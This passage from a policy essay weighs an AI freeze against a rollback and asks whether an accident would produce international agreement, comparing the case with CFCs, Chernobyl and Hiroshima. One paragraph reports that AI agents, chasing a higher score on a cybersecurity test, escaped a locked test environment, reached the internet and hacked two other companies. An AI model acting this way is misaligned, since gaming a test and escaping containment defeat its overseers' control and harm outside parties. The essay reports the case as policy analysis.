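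These benefits make a freeze much easier to defend than a rollback. Semafor's commentary on Plan A argues that today's capabilities would support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now. A politician could therefore promise voters most of the benefits of AI while asking companies to stop building stronger systems, whereas one who supported a rollback would have to tell voters which benefits they would lose.

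### Whether an accident would create agreement

Some people expect a serious accident to do for AI what the ozone measurements did for CFCs, and a recent incident gives them some support. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare.

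"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, though the timing does not show that one caused the other. The public's view seems to have changed less. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said it would, almost the same share as in March. A deadlier accident would probably have a larger effect. But Altman responded by pausing training, and a government might likewise respond to an accident by stopping new models and leaving the old ones in use.

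An accident could also come too late for a rollback. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and CFC makers could not make the problem permanent in that time. If an AI accident involved a model that people had already copied, governments would agree on the danger only after they had lost the best chance to withdraw the model. This is why supporters of the employees' letter want the tools ready in advance. thezvi argues that without this preparation, governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

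Governments might also draw different lessons from an accident. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power and their government closed the country's plants, but neighbouring France kept building reactors. A split like that between major powers would undo a general AI rollback. The cause of an AI accident could be harder to establish than that of a reactor fire. The developer might blame a user, the user might blame the model, and a rival government might suspect a deliberate attack.

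An accident could even speed up the competition. If an AI system disabled a country's power grid, other governments would learn how dangerous such systems are, but also how useful they could be in a war. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb. After an accident, Trump could still object that a slowdown would let China get ahead. Governments would be more likely to choose restraint if the accident convinced them that AI endangers whoever builds it than if it made AI look like an effective weapon.
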